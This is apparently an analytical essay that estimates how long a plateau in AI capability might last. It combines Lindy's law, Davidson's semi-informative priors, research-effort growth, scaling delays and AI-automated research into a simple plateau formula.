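Q Labs has published the clearest measurements of data savings, and it obtained them with transformers.

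## How long a plateau could last

AI capabilities were still rising in December 2026, so no plateau had begun, and one may never come. The length of a plateau would depend on how soon researchers find the missing insight and how much progress known methods can still deliver before then.

The pretraining loss of Anthropic's models has kept falling, according to a chart that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that his charts include three unreleased models from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that the abilities needed for AI research are also becoming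 harder to measure.

Progress may even have sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on eleven weeks of work with the company's internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the scores of Anthropic's models on a broad capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier acceleration to April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared.

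### What drives current progress

Models can become more capable without becoming more data-efficient. Patel argued in June 2026 that more and better data has driven most recent progress, and that it isn't clear data efficiency has improved much. His evidence, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, is that openly available models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Competitors can copy data by collecting a model's answers, but they can't get architectural details or training tricks that way. If those mattered most, Patel reasons, catching up would be harder.

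The argument has a gap because fast copying shows how capability spreads but not how the leading developer achieved it. A model's answers reflect everything that made the model good, including its developer's algorithms, so a competitor that trains on those answers can benefit from the algorithms without knowing what they are.

Kaplan instead writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years, and that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. That is less than three times the computation used to pretrain Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. In a discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov points out that the largest models could still have used more, since Kaplan says only "most". Even so, growth in training computation alone can't explain the improvement.

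Kaplan and Patel may partly be describing the same thing. Researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress by measuring how much less computation a newer model needs to match an older one. Better data also reduces the computation needed. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) says it is quite plausible that data quality accounts for a large part of the measured gains.

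The size of those gains is also uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates them at about sixfold a year. A LessWrong post, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, suggests a figure ten times as large, but a commenter objects that the result depends on comparing new models with unusually inefficient old ones. METR cites estimates of only 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year for small models in the NanoGPT speedrun.

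How long known methods keep working depends on what drives progress. If it is expert data, they will work for as long as developers can find and pay enough experts, and if it is algorithms, for as long as researchers keep improving existing designs. Forethought says that limits on the quantity and quality of data already reduce the gains from larger pretraining runs somewhat, though other methods have kept overall progress going. None of this evidence establishes when known methods will stop working.

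### The length as a sum

Let W be the wait for a sufficient insight, S the time developers then need to recognize it and scale it up, and K the years of progress left in known methods. Then

$$\text{length of plateau}=\max(0,\;W+S-K)$$

If the insight arrives in six years and takes two more to scale up, and known methods keep producing gains for five years, the plateau lasts three years. If the insight arrives in two years, the new method is ready before the known ones stop producing gains, and there is no plateau.

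The calculations below assume K = 5 and S = 2, so a plateau occurs if the wait exceeds three years and lasts more than five years if the wait exceeds eight. The formula also assumes that progress stops abruptly, but a gradual slowdown is at least as likely. A plateau may also appear on only one measure. Kaplan notes that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, so loss could level off while models keep getting better at programming.

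### A forecast from elapsed time

In May 2026, Scott Alexander estimated the wait for the next big breakthrough using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as much longer as it has lasted already. He counts the transformer and the large language model as one breakthrough, nine years old, so his median estimate of the wait for another of that size is nine years.

The rule follows from assuming that today is a random moment in the gap between two breakthroughs. If the gap is G years long, the elapsed fraction T/G is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The remaining wait exceeds t years when G is greater than T + t, which is the same as T/G being less than T/(T + t). So

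$$\Pr(W>t)=\frac{T}{T+t}$$

For T = 9, the wait has a 25 percent chance of being under three years, a 50 percent chance of being under nine, and a 75 percent chance of being under 27. The 90th percentile is 81 years, and the average is infinite because very long waits are not rare enough to keep it finite. With the assumed values of K and S, the chance of a plateau is 9/12, or 75 percent, and the chance of a plateau longer than five years is 9/17, or 53 percent.

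Astral Codex Ten emphasizes the short end of this range. By this rule, even people who think AI needs another breakthrough as big as the transformer should give it a one in four chance of arriving within three years. The same rule gives a one in four chance that it takes more than 27 years, which the post doesn't discuss.

The rule works poorly soon after a breakthrough. In July 2017, one month after the transformer paper, it would have given even odds of another advance of that size by August. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, makes this criticism of the closely related Laplace's rule of succession. Applied to human-level AI, Laplace's rule implies that researchers starting in 1956 had a 50 percent chance of success in the first year and a 91 percent chance in the first ten.

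Davidson's remedy is to choose a more sensible probability for the first year, 1/N, and then lower it with each year of failure. In the version he prefers, after n failures the chance of failing for another m years is

$$\frac{N+n-1}{N+n-1+m}$$

This is the Lindy formula with N − 1 years added to the time already waited. Laplace's rule sets N to 2 and gives a 20 percent chance of human-level AI between 2020 and 2036. Davidson's central choice for that goal is N = 300, which lowers the chance to 4 percent.

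An advance the size of the transformer is much easier than human-level AI, so N should be much smaller. With N = 10 and nine years of failure, the forecast is the same as Lindy's with T = 18. The median wait doubles to 18 years, and the chance of a plateau longer than five years rises from 53 to 69 percent. There is little evidence for choosing N. A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* argues that a "first trial" in research isn't clearly defined, so its probability is meaningless.

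### Counting research effort instead of years

A year of AI research in 2026 involves far more people and computers than a year in 2017. If each unit of research is equally likely to produce the insight, the forecast should count research instead of years. Suppose effort grows in proportion to $e^{gt}$. The Lindy formula becomes

$$\Pr(W>t)=\frac{1-e^{-gT}}{e^{gt}-e^{-gT}}$$

For example, if g = 0.2, the pace of research grows by about 22 percent a year. The nine years since the transformer then contain only as much research as 4.2 years at today's pace. If growth continues, researchers will do that much again in about three years, so the median wait is three years instead of nine. A comment on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* similarly argues that if the number of people interested in the question grows exponentially, the median is one doubling from the end.

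Measured growth depends on what is being counted. Davidson found estimates of 3 to 21 percent a year for the AI research field and preferred 11.4 percent, the average growth in peer-reviewed AI papers over the two decades to 2019. For a single leading lab, a summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* puts the growth rate of labour at about 0.85, which means labour more than doubles every year. The next table shows what each rate implies with T = 9.

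| Growth in research effort | Median wait | 90th percentile | Chance of a plateau | Chance of more than 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (calendar time) | 9 years | 81 years | 75 percent | 53 percent |
| 11.4 percent a year, as for AI papers | 4.5 years | 17 years | 62 percent | 31 percent |
| g = 0.2 | 3 years | 11 years | 50 percent | 17 percent |
| g = 0.85, as for labour at one lab | 0.8 years | 2.7 years | 8 percent | 0.1 percent |

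The last row is surely too optimistic. One lab can double its staff by hiring from others, which adds nothing to the field. Also, most researchers work on improving today's models, and tuning transformers may contribute little to finding a different way of learning.

Growth in effort shortens the long waits most. Moving from calendar time to g = 0.2 cuts the median by a factor of three and the 90th percentile by a factor of more than seven. A plateau of several decades is therefore plausible only if extra research effort doesn't help much.

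### If ideas get harder to find

Economists have evidence that adding researchers often doesn't speed up progress. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom and colleagues found that doubling chip density at the usual pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The number of researchers grew exponentially, while the rate of improvement stayed roughly constant.

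Davidson builds this into his forecast with a standard economic model of research:

$$\dot{A}=\delta L A^{\varphi}$$

A is the level of technology, Ȧ is how fast it rises, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant. If φ is negative, each advance makes the next one harder. He argues that φ must be below 1, because otherwise the growing number of researchers in the 20th century would have made technology improve at an ever faster percentage rate, which did not happen.

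He then assumes that every 1 percent increase in the total research done so far has the same chance of success. Going from 1,000 researcher-years to 1,010 is as likely to succeed as going from 100 to 101. If effort has been growing steadily for a long time, the total rises by the same percentage every year, so each year again has the same chance. The median forecast returns to nine years, and counting effort no longer gives an advantage.

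Alexander says that as easy discoveries run out, the number of researchers usually grows enough to make up for it, which keeps the time between advances about constant. But he says the number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast and AI will soon do research itself, so he treats Lindy's law as an upper bound on how long a plateau could last.

The calendar-time odds and the effort-based odds (g = 0.2) therefore reflect different beliefs about research. The calendar-time table is appropriate if new ideas get harder to find about as fast as the field grows. The effort-based table is appropriate if the missing insight is no harder to find after nine years of searching than it was at the start. Chip density is a single measure that improved steadily, so it is weak evidence about rare conceptual advances. The true odds could easily lie between the two tables.

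### Which breakthroughs count

The answer also depends on the starting date. Besides deep learning and the transformer, Alexander's list of landmarks includes chain of thought, which he dates to 2024. Someone who thinks data efficiency needs an advance as fundamental as deep learning should count from 2010, while someone who thinks another step like reasoning models would be enough can count from 2024.

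A stricter starting date is 1956, when AI research is usually said to have begun, because nobody has yet built a machine that learns as efficiently as a person across many fields.

| Clock starts | 25th percentile, median and 75th percentile by calendar time | Plateau over 5 years, calendar time | Plateau over 5 years, g = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.7, 2 and 6 years | 20 percent | 8 percent |
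| 2017 | 3, 9 and 27 years | 53 percent | 17 percent |
| 2010 | 5, 16 and 48 years | 67 percent | 20 percent |
| 1956 | 23, 70 and 210 years | 90 percent | 20 percent |

Choosing 2017 rather than 1956 as the start year completely changes the result when it is measured in calendar time, but hardly matters when it is measured in research effort, because effort has grown exponentially and so most of it is recent.

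The next big advance may also not fix data efficiency. Chain of thought made models much better at mathematics and programming, but developers still hire experts for each new skill. If only half of future breakthroughs would help, the calendar forecast is the same as for T = 18, with a 69 percent chance of a plateau longer than five years. With g = 0.2, that chance rises from 17 to 30 percent.

This adjustment may overestimate how long a plateau in capability would last. A breakthrough could end the plateau without making models learn from less data, for example by making computation much cheaper. Models could then improve for many years without reaching human-like data efficiency.

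### From an idea to a working system

The assumed two years for scaling up an insight is shorter than the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT, the most famous example. Astral Codex Ten argues that developers spent most of those five years building bigger models and wouldn't have to do so again. The chips and data centres now exist, so a lab willing to bet on a new method could test it at large scale almost immediately.

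Some improvements have spread much faster. Muon, a method for updating a network's parameters, first appeared in the NanoGPT speedrun in late 2024. By the following summer, the Chinese developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 had used it in models thousands of times larger. But a new kind of learner might not fit into an existing training program the way a new optimizer does.

Forethought describes a further delay that it calls a "paradigm tax". AI agents are good at machine learning research partly because they trained on millions of articles, discussions and programs about today's methods. Almost no such material would exist for a new method. Because current models learn inefficiently, they couldn't learn to use it well from a handful of papers. Developers would have to generate a large body of examples first, which could slow the adoption even of a method that fixed the inefficiency.

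If scaling up took five years instead of two, a plateau would be certain under the other assumptions, because known methods would run out before any new one was ready. The chance of a plateau longer than five years would rise from 53 to 64 percent by calendar time, and from 17 to 33 percent with g = 0.2.

The insight might also exist already. If a neglected paper contains it, W is zero and the plateau lasts only as long as it takes to recognize the idea and scale it up. Alexander similarly thinks that when scaling stops working, labs will spend a few months trying proposals they already have, and progress will then continue from where it left off.

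His scenario suggests an effect that the formula leaves out. A plateau would itself push researchers and money towards alternatives, which should shorten the remaining wait. But for a plateau to last only a few months, a good enough proposal must exist, and labs must be able to recognize and scale it in that time. No alternative tested so far has come close to the necessary saving in data.

### If computing power grows more slowly

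Researchers need computers to test ideas, so slower growth in computing power could lengthen the wait. If total research effort stopped growing today after rising at g = 0.2 since 2017, the chance of a plateau longer than five years would be 34 percent. This is twice the figure for continued growth but well below the calendar forecast, because effort would remain at its present high level.

Less computation could also make existing ideas less useful, because many improvements help large models more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers in which mixture-of-experts models give a 1.1-fold saving in a small training run and a 4-fold saving in one 100,000 times larger. If training runs stopped growing, researchers would lose the extra gains that come with scale. Davidson thinks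 this effect is probably small, because companies seem to measure their algorithmic progress every few months, so their measurements mostly exclude those gains.

Others give computing power a larger role. The summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* estimates that allowing for limits on computing power cuts the returns to research about threefold, to below one. At that level, each round of improvement would produce a smaller one, so automated research would not speed itself up without more chips.

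Slower growth in computing power would also affect K, but it is unclear in which direction. Developers would take longer to reach the largest useful models, so known methods would keep working for longer. But progress would also be slower, which might look much like a plateau even though the methods still worked.

### AI agents as researchers

Patel says AI companies plan to automate AI research first and have the automated researchers solve data efficiency. The evidence so far that AI research can be automated is strongest for small, measurable improvements.

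In Prime Intellect's optimizer runs, the best agent, which used Claude Fable 5, closed 81.7 percent of the gap to the human record in 8.7 days and 811 experiments. It had closed about 41 percent after one day. Claude Opus 5 was next, closing 53.6 percent, while GPT-5.5 closed 8.1 percent. The agents were working towards a result that people had already shown was possible and got an exact score after each attempt, whereas a search for a new way of learning offers neither.

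AI's results on the full speedrun are less impressive, though older. METR classified 77 records set by March 2026 and found four in which an AI system was credited. None of the four involved a deep idea by METR's criteria, though one system did discover that the program had been ignoring a setting for months, which no human contestant had noticed. METR cautions that four records are too few to show that AI has shallower ideas than people, since most human records were also modest.

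Agents have improved quickly at some other research tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 on a test of reproducing published research results, and had nearly mastered the test 15 months later. Researchers need to be able to reproduce results, but this task again starts from someone else's idea.

METR's assessment suggests that AI already speeds up research at Anthropic, and tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the company's current acceleration to it. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, calculates how much research labour would have to speed up to double overall progress. Training computation also contributes to capability, so doubling progress through better software alone requires software to improve two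 to three times as fast. Improving software takes both labour and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the software factor, or four to nine times. Allowing for ideas that get harder to find, she guesses about ten times.

By the same reasoning, a tenfold speed-up in labour makes software progress only about three times as fast, so a new breakthrough would not arrive ten times sooner. The speed-up would also use up known methods more quickly. Faster research can therefore make a plateau more likely but shorter. If AI doubles the speed of both kinds of research but scaling up still takes two years, known methods last 2.5 years instead of five. By calendar time, the chance of a plateau then rises from 75 to 90 percent, while the chance of one longer than five years falls from 53 to 45 percent.

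This assumes that AI helps equally with both kinds of research. METR measured progress mostly on well-specified tasks. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, told Transformer for *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that even a very good automated researcher would probably be weaker at finding new paradigms. He also thinks many research skills depend on experience that nobody has written down. If so, AI could quickly use up the known methods, leaving people to find the next one at close to the old speed.

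Forethought is more optimistic, because a learning method can carry over to new subjects even when a trained model can't. The transformer, for example, was first used for text and also works for images and sound. Automated researchers could therefore look for a data-efficient learner using computer-based tasks, then apply it to the rest of the economy. The search is the weakest part of this argument, because nobody has shown that current agents can discover such a learner.

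### Current forecasts

Several forecasters now expect AI to automate much of AI research within a few years. In 2026 the AI Futures Project moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid 2028. He defines this as the point when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026) stresses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

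Davidson's 2021 forecast was far more cautious, with an 8 percent chance of human-level AI by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100. He said that his framework should serve only as a starting point. He deliberately ignored evidence about how close researchers were to human-level AI, and the progress since 2021 is evidence of that kind.

These forecasts are mostly about automation, not data efficiency, but they can give a rough range for W. According to Transformer, both sides broadly agree that human-level AI needs new discoveries. Optimists expect those discoveries within months once AI does the research. If automation arrives in mid-2028 and the insight follows within a year, W is about 2.5 years, and with K = 5 and S = 2 there is no plateau.

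Sceptics think the discoveries could take five years, 20 years or longer. Counting from now, the same values of K and S give a plateau of two years if the discoveries take five years, and 17 years if they take 20.
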